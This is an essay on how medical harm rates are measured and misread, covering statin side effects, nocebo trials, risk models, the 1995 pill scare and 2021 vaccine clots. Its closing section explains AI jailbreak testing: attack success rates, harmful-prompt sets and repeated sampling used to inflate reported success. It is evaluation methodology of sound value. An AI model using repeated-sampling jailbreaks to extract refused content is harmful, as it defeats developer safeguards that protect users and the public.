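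The number needed to harm depends on when the researchers stop counting. Sixteen of the trials tested moderate statin doses against placebo, with about 48,000 people in each group. By the end of the first year, 386 more people had reported muscle symptoms on statins than on placebo, or about one extra person in 124. In later years, 186 more people first reported symptoms on placebo than on statins, which reduced the final gap to 200, or one in 240. Perhaps some people whose muscles hurt early because of the statin would have had pain later anyway, though chance could also explain the change.

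All of these figures count people who reported symptoms at least once, so someone with one sore week counts the same as someone in pain every month. Suppose that, out of 100 people, ten have pain every month for a year and another twenty have it once. Then 30% of people have pain, but there are 140 episodes. A drug that only made existing pain recur more often would do harm without raising that percentage. Reith and colleagues checked for this by counting every report, and the relative increase was about the same.

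The way researchers ask about symptoms affects the rates even more. Bastian points out in her PLOS article that people report far more events when researchers read them a list than when researchers wait for complaints. Across the statin trials, the share of participants who reported muscle symptoms in the first year ranged from 1.0% to 60.5%, counting the statin and placebo groups together. This difference does not mean that the statin in one trial was 60 times as hard on the muscles as the statin in another.

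The relative increase didn't seem to depend on how many people complained. If it is 7% in every trial, it adds less than one person per 1,000 where 1% of people complain, but 25 or more where 60% do. The figure of 11 per 1,000 is an average over trials that asked about complaints in different ways, so it is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

Reith and colleagues also estimated how many of the complaints were due to the drug. For every 100 reports from people on placebo, a similar group on statins makes 107. The drug accounts for 7 of those 107, or about one in 15, with a confidence interval from about one in 26 to one in 11. For the strongest doses, the estimate is one in 10, and the upper limit is about one in seven. Reith and colleagues concluded that statins are not the cause in more than 90% of people who report symptoms, but the data for strong doses are only just consistent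 with that. The estimate is a net figure, so if statins relieved muscle pain in some people, they must have caused more of it in others than the estimate shows.

For a patient with aching legs, one in 15 is a much more useful starting point than 27%, because she probably wants to know how likely it is that the tablets are causing the pain. But it is still a rate for a group, and her doctor should revise the estimate for her if, for instance, a blood test shows muscle damage.

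### Severity

Doctors call an adverse event severe if it is intense, and serious if it has grave consequences. A severe headache may not be serious, for example, while a stroke with mild symptoms usually is. The FDA counts an event as serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts or keeps the patient in hospital, leaves a lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Doctors can also classify other important medical events as serious if they might lead to one of these outcomes without treatment.

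Cancer trials commonly grade each event from 1 to 5, where 1 is mild, 2 is moderate, 3 is severe, 4 is life-threatening and 5 is death. Researchers often combine the grades and report the percentage of patients with an event of "any grade". Two drugs could each cause nausea of any grade in 40% of patients and still differ greatly in severity. On the first, 39 patients in 100 might feel slightly queasy and one might be unable to keep food down, while on the second the split might be 20 and 20. Most people would strongly prefer the first drug, but the any-grade rate is the same for both. Because mild events are usually much more common than dangerous ones, the any-grade rate mostly measures mild events.

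Statins can cause muscle problems that range from mild to severe. The review *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* sorts these problems into classes and gives an incidence of 1.5 to 26% for the mildest class and about two cases per million users a year for the most severe. In the pooled trials, 0.08% of people on statins and 0.04% of those on placebo had myopathy (disease or damage of the muscle itself). The excess among people on statins was 8 cases per 100,000 person-years.

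Statins caused a much larger share of the myopathy than of the ordinary aches, which are more common and usually not due to the drug. In the first year, the rate of myopathy was about three times as high on statins as on placebo, so the drug caused about two thirds of the cases in the statin group. A single percentage for "muscle problems" would obscure this difference.

Reith and colleagues think that most of the extra muscle pain was mild, but the evidence is indirect because the trials didn't consistently record whether people stopped their tablets because of pain. In the one trial with suitable data, people who reported symptoms in the first year took their tablets about as reliably as people who didn't. Unbearable pain was therefore probably uncommon, though people sometimes tolerate considerable pain to protect their hearts.

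### The other effects on statin labels

In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) searched European labels for five statins and found 66 listed effects that the collaboration hadn't already studied. They then compared how often each effect occurred on statins and on placebo in the same 19 trials. Testing 66 effects at the usual 5% level would produce about three significant results on average even if statins caused none of them. The team therefore used a stricter method that limits the share of false findings, and only four effects met its threshold.

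| Effect | Rate per year on statin | Rate per year on placebo | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal liver transaminases (enzymes measured in blood) | 0.30% | 0.22% | 41% |
| Other abnormal liver tests | 0.25% | 0.20% | 26% |
| Changes in the urine, such as protein | 0.21% | 0.18% | 18% |
| Oedema (swelling from fluid) | 1.38% | 1.31% | 7% |

The 41% increase in abnormal liver enzymes amounts to only 9 more people per 10,000 each year, and there was no sign of more hepatitis or liver failure. Higher doses produced more abnormal liver tests, which is good evidence that the drug causes them. Higher doses did not significantly increase swelling or urine changes, so those findings are less certain.

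The effects that didn't pass include memory loss, depression, poor sleep and sexual problems. Reith and colleagues say these were added to the labels mainly because of case reports and studies in which patients knew what they were taking. Someone who reads that statins cause insomnia may blame the tablet for a bad night and tell a doctor, whose report then makes the label seem right. Reith and colleagues want regulators to revise the labels.

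I would be slower to dismiss the milder complaints, if "I" were the patient's doctor, than the dangerous ones.

Four of the 19 trials, with more than a third of the participants, mainly recorded serious events, or serious events and a selected list of others, so they could easily have missed a few weeks of bad sleep. The pooled trials had a good chance of detecting a 9% increase in an event that happens to 1% of people a year, but a much smaller chance with rarer events, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the drug has no effect.

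Still, unreliable rates can cause harm. Articles published in 2012 and 2013 claimed that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of patients. Reith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 people in the UK stopped taking statins between October 2013 and March 2014, which could lead to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over the following decade.

### SAMSON and the nocebo effect

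A person whose legs hurt whenever she takes a statin may accept that the drug rarely causes pain and still believe that she is one of the exceptions. She can't find out from a trial that gives each person either the statin or a placebo, because it doesn't compare the same person's symptoms on both.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial called SAMSON that did make this comparison. It enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects that began within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles to use in random order, one a month for a year. Four held a statin, four held identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms daily in a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

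The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. Taking a tablet nearly doubled people's symptoms, but it made little difference whether the tablet contained a statin. This is the nocebo effect, in which people develop real symptoms because they expect a treatment to harm them.

Howard and colleagues summarised the result as a "nocebo ratio", which is the increase in symptoms on placebo divided by the increase on the statin:

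(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3, or about 0.9

This gives the popular summary that 90% of statin side effects are nocebo. The 90% is a ratio of group averages, not a share of each patient's symptoms or a proportion of patients. The researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average those, but some participants felt no worse on the statin than on nothing, or even better, so their denominators were close to zero or negative. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a confidence interval too wide to be useful (−62.3 to 66.7). The number needed to harm has the same problem when the excess is close to zero.

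The individual records are more informative than the ratio. Participant 53 had almost no symptoms all year, despite having previously given up statins. Participant 10 had intense symptoms with or without tablets. Participant 45 felt similarly bad on the statin and the placebo, but better when taking no tablets. All three had previously blamed statins for symptoms. Without the empty bottles, participants 10 and 45 would have looked alike, because both felt bad on both kinds of tablet.

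Repetition makes a trial like this useful for one person. If someone takes the statin for one month and placebo for another, the statin month has an even chance of being worse even if the tablets make no difference. With four months of each in a fully random order, the chance that all four statin months will be worse than every placebo month is only one in 70. Such a result would be fairly good evidence about that person, though among 60 participants we should expect about one by luck.

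Doctors often run a less careful version of this test by stopping the drug to see whether the symptoms go away. In SAMSON, symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped the statin and 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. Quick relief is therefore almost no help in judging whether the statin caused the symptoms. Patients also tend to stop when they feel worst and restart when they feel well, so ordinary changes in symptoms can look like effects of the drug.

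SAMSON also shows how a rate changes depending on whether months or people are counted. Participants stopped early because of intolerable symptoms in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months. But 43% of participants stopped at least one statin month early, and 38% stopped at least one placebo month early.

Six months after the trial, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again. Seeing their own results probably helped, but the trial had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen theirs, so we can't tell how much. The trial tested one statin at one dose and excluded people whose symptoms take longer to appear.

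A larger trial, StatinWISE, had similar results. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, gave 200 people three two-month periods on a statin and three on placebo. On a ten-point scale, muscle symptoms were 0.11 points lower on the statin, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 113 people who finished and received their results, 17 had scored at least one point worse on the statin. Their doctors told them that the statin might be contributing to their symptoms, but nine of the 17 planned to restart it anyway. Some of the 17 may have been sensitive to statins, but because symptoms come and go, some people would have been in this group even if the drug had no effect on anyone.

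StatinWISE's weakness is that 86 people didn't finish. Eighteen withdrew because of intolerable muscle symptoms during a statin period, compared with 13 during a placebo period. These numbers are too small to rule out a doubling of the risk, and the people with the worst reactions to statins may be the ones who left.

If expecting harm can produce symptoms, a list of side effects can too, particularly one without placebo rates. Bastian finds the evidence on whether such information harms people fairly reassuring. SAMSON is less reassuring, at least for a drug with a reputation like statins', though it didn't test how a warning's wording affects people.

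### Harms too rare for a trial to count

Repeated crossover works only for harms that go away and can safely come back. For rare and dangerous harms, researchers must study large numbers of people, and trials often record no cases.

If a drug's true risk of liver failure were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases among 300 people who took it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trial of 300 people with no cases is therefore only just compatible with a risk of 1 in 100. In general, when there are no cases among *n* people, the upper 95% limit on the risk is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no cases in 3,000 people, the risk could still be about 1 in 1,000.

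The rule needs a reasonably large group. Bastian gives the example of space diving, which both of the people who had tried it recently survived. The rule would put the upper limit for the risk of death at three divided by two, or 150%, which is impossible. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 78%, so the survival of both divers is compatible with a sport that kills most people who try it. When she included an earlier attempt, one of the three divers had died.

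The rule also implies that researchers need about 30,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Few trials are that large. A single case would also be weak evidence that the drug caused the harm, unless the harm almost never happens without the drug. Bastian notes that for about a quarter of drugs, some serious adverse effects become known only after approval.

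Many of these come to light through spontaneous reports, which patients and doctors send to regulators or companies when they suspect a drug caused a reaction. The FDA requires labels to list reactions found this way separately from trial results, with a statement that people reported them voluntarily "from a population of uncertain size". Both the number of reactions and the number of people who took the drug are unknown. Suppose a regulator has 50 reports. If people reported one case in ten and 100,000 people took the drug, the rate was 1 in 200. If they reported half the cases and 10 million people took it, the rate was 1 in 100,000. Some of the 50 reported reactions may also have had other causes.

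The number of reports can rise even when the harm hasn't changed. Most cases normally go unreported, but news coverage can produce a rush of reports. Bastian says perhaps only 10% of people in the UK and Australia know they can report a side effect. Companies ordinarily leave the number of reports off the label because, as the FDA notes, it can quickly go out of date.

Spontaneous reports are still very good at revealing harms that rarely occur without a drug. The FDA generally wants companies to list an event such as liver failure after one or two cases, unless they can rule out the drug as the cause. A few cases can be enough to show that a drug is dangerous for some people, long before anyone can estimate how often it harms them.

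### When risk models disagree

Doctors who want a figure closer to one patient's risk often use a risk model, which combines facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking into a probability. In 2019, guidelines in England recommended a model called QRISK2 for deciding who should take a statin. Patients qualified if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, tested how much such a figure depends on the model builders' choices. Using the records of 3.8 million patients, they built a model with the same risk factors as QRISK2. They then added factors in stages, including other illnesses, the calendar year and the patient's region. Finally, they changed how they filled in missing measurements such as cholesterol.

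For women whose risk was between 9% and 10% according to the original model, the final version gave risks from 4.4% to 16.3%, even after leaving out the most extreme 5%. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. A doctor could tell a woman that she was just below the threshold for a statin, far below it or well above it, depending on the model.

The models scored almost the same on standard tests of accuracy. One common measure, the C statistic, is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk develops the disease sooner. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. All the models scored 0.86 or 0.87. The patients were aged 25 to 84, and any sensible model will rank an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old. Easy pairs like this probably account for much of the score, so it can stay high even when the models rank two people of the same age differently.

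The calendar year caused the most disagreement. Among otherwise similar patients, the rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year. At that pace it halves in 17 years, about the length of the study. A model that ignores the date estimates today's patients' risk partly from people in the 1990s. This reference class problem has a partial solution. Checking predictions separately for recent patients, as Roth and Tolbert recommend for any group that matters, would reveal the error.

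Adding the year creates a problem, because rates may have fallen partly as a result of more people taking statins. If so, doctors who used the lower figures to withhold statins would remove one of the reasons the figures were low. Pate and colleagues also had no data on diet or exercise, so the true uncertainty about each patient is probably larger than the range they found. Little of that range can be due to chance in the choice of patients, because they used millions of records. Models built from a few hundred patients would have that chance variation as well.

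### Sorting a trial by risk

Risk models can also make a trial's results more useful for individual patients. In a risk-based subgroup analysis, researchers use a model to estimate each participant's risk at the start of the trial. They then group participants by that risk and compare treated and untreated people within each group. This gives a separate estimate of the benefit or excess risk for each group, instead of one average for everybody.

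The more familiar approach is to compare men with women, then old with young, and so on. With many comparisons, some differences will look important by chance. In the statin trials of low or moderate doses, women on statins had 9% more muscle symptoms than women on placebo, while men had no increase. This difference looked convincing on its own, but Reith and colleagues didn't find it when they compared stronger doses with weaker ones, and concluded that it might not be real.

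Starting risk matters because a treatment that reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion helps high-risk people most. *Reading the Forecast Backward*, a blog post by jamesstein18 defending preventive medicine, gives the example of a 30% relative reduction, which prevents 6 to 9 events per 100 people whose ten-year risk is 20 to 30%. The post also says that the treatment lowers the risk of everyone who takes it. A trial can't confirm this, because completely protecting a few people could produce the same average.

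Reith and colleagues give a similar comparison for statins. Lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L with statins for five years prevents about 50 major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, per 1,000 people who already have vascular disease, and about 25 per 1,000 people who don't and are therefore at lower risk. In both groups, statins cause about 11 episodes of mostly mild muscle pain per 1,000 people.

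The analysis depends on how accurately the model sorts people by risk. For example, a QRISK2-style model might put a woman's risk at just under 10%. If a statin would cut her risk by a quarter and her true risk is 16.3%, treating 1,000 women like her for ten years would prevent about 41 cases of cardiovascular disease. If her true risk is 4.4%, treatment would prevent about 11 cases, roughly the same as the number of episodes of muscle pain it would cause, though most people would consider a stroke much worse than muscle pain.

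## Surveys and case histories: how medical rates are misread

Most misreadings of a rate begin when the reader overlooks one of its parts, such as the unit being counted or the comparison group. Researchers usually study this by showing people a figure and asking what it means, but what people say in a survey may differ from what they would do. Case histories can show that people acted on a published rate, though it's harder to prove that they did so because they misread it.

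### Percentages without a unit

In the best-known survey of this kind, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) paid 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens to interpret a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. They picked the best and worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the third, that when the weather is like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

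In New York, about two thirds of people chose the "days" reading. Only a fifth to a third did in the European cities, where people most often chose "time" and most often picked "days" as the worst reading. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Even in the United States, many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean 20% of the area or of the time, according to the psychologist Susan Joslyn in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

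Hearing more probability forecasts doesn't help people understand them much. Dutch forecasters had published probabilities since 1975, while the Greek mass media didn't use them at all. Yet the "days" reading was no more common in the cities with longer experience, except New York. People who had heard such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose that reading. Experts may be partly to blame for the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 30 to 70% chance of rain as both "possible" and "in some places", which mixes up how likely the rain is with how much of the country will get it.

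The survey probably overstates the confusion a little. "Days like tomorrow" is an odd phrase, and some people who rejected it may have understood the forecast. The "region" reading is also closer to the truth than it looks, because the US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain for each point in the forecast area. If showers were certain to cover 30% of the region and nobody knew where, each point would have a 30% chance of rain. But a 30% forecast doesn't mean that it must rain somewhere in the region.

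The misreadings hardly affected what people said they would do. People were asked how high the chance of rain must be before they took an umbrella on a one-hour errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose "days", 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region". That makes sense because all three readings give a similar chance of getting wet on a short walk.

The unit matters much more when people face a risk repeatedly. Gigerenzer and Galesic quote a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page that described condoms as 85 to 98% effective at preventing pregnancy. Such figures normally count the women who become pregnant in their first year of using a method, but a reader might think that 2 to 15% of sexual encounters lead to pregnancy. If each encounter carried an independent 2% risk, a woman who had sex 100 times a year would have an 87% chance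 of becoming pregnant that year, compared with 2% if the figure counts women.

Gigerenzer and Galesic didn't test how people read the condom figure. Before their own survey about fluoxetine, they found only one study of this ambiguity in the medical risk literature. There is good evidence that when a figure doesn't state its unit, different people assume different ones, but little evidence on how often this happens in a doctor's office.

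### Side effects the drug did not cause

A speaker at a national meeting of a German women's health group said she had stopped taking the contraceptive pill because of its package leaflet. She had read there that more than 1 in 10 women, as she put it, "experience depression due to the pill". But leaflets in Germany and the UK list how often users have a problem without listing how often non-users have it.

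Mühlbauer and Mühlhauser (2015), in *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets*, tested whether health professionals mistake the listed frequency of a side effect for how often the drug causes it. They gave 379 professionals and students extracts from leaflets for a contraceptive pill or a statin, and asked how often the drug *caused* a symptom. The leaflets didn't contain enough information to work this out, so a careful reader would give a lower figure than the one listed, or no answer. Of 80 gynaecologists, 70% gave the listed frequency for depression on the pill and 9% gave a higher one. All 39 final-year medical students gave the listed frequency or a higher one for muscle pain on a statin.

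The answer choices made these results look worse than they were. The statin leaflet listed muscle pain as affecting between 1 and 10 patients in 100, and the choices were 0, 1, more than 1, and more than 10. A student who thought nine patients had muscle pain, two of them because of the drug, would have had to choose "more than 1", which counted as wrong.

On another question, 62% of the medical students made a less excusable error. They said that none of 100 people *not* taking the statin would have muscle pain, but in the pooled statin trials, more than a quarter of people on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness.

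Health professionals still misread side-effect rates when placebo figures were added. Mühlbauer and Mühlhauser showed 124 diabetes specialists, mostly doctors and nurses, that 9.5% of people on statins had muscle pain compared with 9.2% on placebo. Asked how much of the pain the statin caused, about half chose the answer that matched the full 9.5%, and only 13% said none. These were convenience samples from lectures and training courses, so the percentages may not hold for all doctors, but the error was common in every group.

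The evidence about the general public is weaker than it first appears. Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, gave 106 people a standard leaflet for an invented drug. For each of four side effects, only two or three people gave the right number of cases caused by the drug. But the leaflet had no figures for people not taking the drug, and the online form required an answer, so they could only have been right by guessing. The result is good evidence that the leaflet lacks information people need, but little evidence of how they read the information it does contain.

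### Relative risks taken for absolute ones

A reader who learns that a drug doubles a risk still needs to know the original risk, and some would struggle to work out the new one even then. Fallon, Bargary and colleagues (2024), in *Words and numbers*, surveyed 203 medical and journalism students in Ireland, and two of their questions involved doubling or halving a risk. Of the medical students, 89% got both right, compared with 51% of the journalism students. The questions gave the original risk, which news stories often omit, so the survey didn't test whether students would notice that it was missing.

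Professionals who can do the arithmetic may still be swayed by a large percentage. In *Risk Communication*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer report that health authorities making funding decisions rated rehabilitation and screening programmes much more highly when they saw the benefits expressed as relative risk reductions. This evidence is about benefits, but relative figures can exaggerate harms in the same way.

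Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer use two types of contraceptive pill to show how much the choice of measure matters. If 6 in 20,000 women have a blood clot on one type and 3 in 20,000 on the other, switching to the safer type cuts the risk by 50%. The same difference of three women raises the number without a clot from 19,994 to 19,997, an increase of 0.015%.

### Frequency mistaken for severity

Some people read a percentage as a measure of how bad a problem will be. In the fluoxetine survey, the people who expected sex to be less enjoyable made this mistake, including 11 of the 52 older people with weaker number skills. Some people in Amsterdam also took the chance of rain to mean the amount of rain. People who make this mistake think they will definitely have a moderate problem, when the doctor meant that the problem might not happen and could be slight or serious if it did.

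It is less clear whether people fear a common, milder side effect more than a rare and dangerous one. The speaker at the German meeting gave up the pill because of its supposed effects on her mood and energy. As we'll see, many British women gave it up for fear of blood clots, which are far rarer but can kill. A 10% chance of depression may reasonably worry someone more than a tiny chance of a clot, so neither choice shows that anyone ignored severity. To test this properly, researchers would have to vary a harm's frequency and severity separately and ask people to compare the risks.

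### People who think the rate is about others

A patient can understand a rate and still believe that it doesn't apply to her. Gigerenzer and Galesic suggest that optimists who hear "three to five patients out of 10" assume that those patients will be other people. They don't offer data for this, but it suggests a second possible reason why the psychiatrist's fluoxetine patients became calmer when he changed his wording. The patients may have now understood him, or each may have expected to be one of the lucky ones. The "region" reading of the rain forecast similarly lets people assume that the rain will fall somewhere else.

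There is better evidence that people are optimistic about themselves in general. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 American students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely.

However, many of the students could have been right. If one person in ten carries all the risk of a drug reaction, nine people in ten can truthfully say that their risk is below average. The tenth would be wrong to say so, but researchers can't identify her from a survey of opinions. They need to know each person's risk factors, or follow people and see what happens to them.

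A person's reason for thinking her risk is low is therefore more informative than her optimism. Having taken earlier doses without trouble can justify lowering her estimate, but feeling that such things happen to other people doesn't, because most people who had the reaction probably felt the same.

Others reject the number because the harm will either happen to them or not. Gigerenzer and colleagues found a similar response among journalists in Italy, where a meteorologist complained that they turned his percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain". The chance is still worth knowing even though only one outcome will occur, as it was for the card player betting on a single deal.

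### The 1995 pill warning

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain desogestrel or gestodene, carried about twice the older pills' risk of blood clots in the veins. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer describe the warning as announcing a 100% increase, and it has become a standard example of how reporting relative risks can cause harm.

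The announcement went badly. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of the British Parliament, the government had posted 190,000 letters the day before and planned to inform the public in the afternoon, once doctors and pharmacists had read them. Reporters began calling at 9 am, so officials moved the announcement up to noon. The Independent reported that worried women overwhelmed surgeries with calls, and that many surgeries hadn't yet heard the news.

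The absolute risks were small. A health minister told Parliament that the official estimates were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones, or about 1 and 2 in 6,700. The popular version, in which the risk rose from 1 to 2 in 7,000, is therefore roughly correct if it refers to the risk per year. The difference of 15 per 100,000 means one additional clot a year for about every 6,700 women who take a newer pill instead of an older one. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put the risk at about 10 per 100,000 for women not on the pill and 60 per 100,000 in pregnancy.

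These absolute figures are less certain than they look. The Department of Health later gave a rate of 25 per 100,000 for the newer pills, and rates for pill users in different studies ranged from 8 to 62.

Researchers also dispute whether the newer pills doubled the risk. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) go too far in *Health information and health outcomes* when they write that later evidence disproved the studies behind the warning. Some later studies found no difference, but Medsafe (2000), New Zealand's medicines regulator, still held that the newer pills carried about double the risk. The 2014 paper *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* states that studies since 1995 have shown a higher risk. In an analysis of British patient records up to 1999, the estimated risk was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). The warning was probably right that the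 newer pills carried a higher risk, and perhaps right that the risk was double.

A woman on a newer pill therefore had a good reason to switch to an older one, which would have halved her risk of a clot without making pregnancy more likely. She could see this from the relative risk alone, but she needed the absolute risks to decide whether to stop taking the pill altogether. By Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's figures, stopping would have reduced her yearly risk from 30 per 100,000 to 10 if she didn't become pregnant, but raised it to 60 if she did. If we treat a pregnancy as lasting a year, stopping would have lowered her risk only if her chance of becoming pregnant was below 40%.

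Most women seem to have stayed on some kind of pill. Martin, Hilton and Kerry's *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* studied prescriptions at 100 general practices and found that the share of women prescribed any pill had fallen by only 3.5% six months later. BPAS, an abortion provider, said that 41% of women stopped taking the pill immediately, but some of them may have started another brand soon afterwards. If the BPAS figure came from its own patients, it would also greatly overrepresent women who stopped and became pregnant.

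Even a small number of women going without contraception can lead to many pregnancies. According to The Independent's *Abortions rise by 8 per cent after contraceptive pill scare*, doctors in England and Wales carried out 177,225 abortions in 1996, over 13,500 more than in 1995 and the first increase in five years. The Independent's *Health* reported that the rate among teenagers rose by nearly 16%.

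A rise after a warning could have had other causes. To test this, Del Bono and colleagues measured the change between the months before and after October 1995, then compared it with the change a year earlier to remove the usual seasonal pattern. They estimated that the warning raised conceptions by 5.7 to 7.4% and abortions by 6.4 to 9.5%, depending on how many months they included. Abortions rose most among women under 20, by about 13%. They found no significant change when they ran the same comparison for 1996 and 1997, years without a warning.

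This is fairly strong evidence that the warning led to more abortions. The main weakness is that conceptions didn't clearly rise until January 1996. Women may have finished their packets first or taken time to become fertile again, but the delay leaves some room for another cause that began that winter.

The evidence that a *misreading* caused the rise is much weaker. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer argue that many unwanted pregnancies might have been avoided if women had known the absolute risks. This is plausible, but nobody gave a similar group of women the absolute risks to see whether fewer of them would stop taking the pill. Some women may have stopped because they couldn't reach a doctor, or because they no longer trusted experts who had recently told them that their pill was safe. The Independent's *Health* reported that Ann Furedi, a family planning campaigner, thought the government could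 have presented the same findings as good news, since the older pills had turned out to be safer than the newer ones.

### The 2021 vaccine clots

The pill warning left out the absolute risk. In the spring of 2021, the public had a figure for the absolute risk from AstraZeneca's covid vaccine, but it was an average over people of very different ages.

Doctors had begun to see a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets (cells that help blood clot) in people who had recently been given the vaccine. By the end of March, Britain's medicines regulator had received 79 reports of it, including 19 deaths, after about 20 million doses, or about 4 cases per million doses. Reporting was voluntary, so the true rate may have been higher.

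Britain had vaccinated its oldest people first, so the overall rate mostly described older people, who had the lowest risk of these clots. When the regulator presented its findings on 7 April, it used estimates by age from the Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk. The estimates compared serious harms from the vaccine with the intensive care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks, assuming covid was fairly uncommon.

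| Age | Serious harms from the vaccine, per 100,000 people | Intensive care admissions prevented, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 |

A 25-year-old who applied the overall rate of 0.4 per 100,000 to herself would have underestimated her risk by nearly two thirds, while a 65-year-old would have overestimated his by a factor of two. The benefits differed even more between age groups. The vaccine prevented about 70 admissions for every serious harm in the older group, but in the younger group serious harms slightly outnumbered the admissions prevented.

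On the same day, the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 have a different vaccine if one was available. In May they extended this to people under 40. Their advice depended on how much covid was around, because the vaccine prevents more admissions when infections are common. With about ten times as many infections, the vaccine would prevent an estimated 6.9 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, compared with 1.1 serious harms. The risk from the vaccine was the same in both estimates, so a young person couldn't have decided whether to have it by knowing only her own risk of a clot.

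## Tests of AI models: what harmful-output and jailbreak rates measure

The overall clot rate was a poor guide for most people because it averaged over ages with very different risks. Safety tests of AI models also average over prompts, some of which almost never get a harmful reply while others nearly always do. Testers choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, and any of these choices can change the published percentage more than a real difference between two models would.

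### What an attack success rate estimates

Many tests use jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Testers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge decided an attempt had worked. Each goal, such as getting help with a phishing website, counts once in the denominator, whether testers try it once or hundreds of times.

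Chouldechova and colleagues apply the reasoning from their hypothetical clinical trial to these rates. If one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of the goals in a test and another on 40%, calling the first one better generalizes beyond the test, just as calling a treatment superior generalizes beyond the trial. Medical researchers can usually name what they are estimating, such as three-year survival among patients with a particular disease, but jailbreak researchers often leave this vague. Chouldechova and colleagues want them to state what counts as success, what range of requests the test prompts represent, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the number of attempts. These correspond closely to the event, the reference class and the period of exposure.

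A harmful-output rate can be misleading if some of the test prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, each meant to break an AI company's usage policy. Models had complied with 31 to 52% of them on the first attempt, without any jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The researchers who made the set had reported a success rate of over 80% in that category against two OpenAI models, which implied that the company was failing to enforce its own rules, but many of the answers they counted probably weren't harmful.

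Developers more often err in the other direction and use a challenge set, a collection of prompts chosen because models are likely to fail on them. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on several such sets don't represent average production traffic, the real messages that users send.

A challenge set can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over earlier ones. OpenAI took one group of jailbreak prompts from automated attackers that it had instructed to defeat its earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused more of these prompts than its predecessors did, which OpenAI says it expected because of how the prompts were designed. Similarly, a new drug tested only on patients who had reacted badly to the old one would look safer even if both drugs harmed equally many people overall. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that it hadn't used in training Astra.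 That helps to show whether Astra had merely learned to resist one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the advantage of facing prompts designed for other models.

### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an unfair comparison is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak and 0.31 for an established one. They sampled one reply per prompt for the established jailbreak, so its figure is a one-shot rate. They sampled 392 replies per prompt for their own, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising reply, and the prompt counted as a success if the judge rated that reply a success. The resulting figure is close to a best-of-392 rate, which counts a prompt as a success if any of its 392 replies works.

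By the repeated-exposure formula, a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The new method may have been better, but it could have scored much higher than the old one just by having more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much it matters which settings are used to control how randomly a model picks its words. They ran 100 prompts on two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, with 49 replies per prompt at each setting. The best-of-49 rate rose as the replies became more random, but the average one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, so a reader who saw only the one-shot rate would conclude that the settings hardly mattered.

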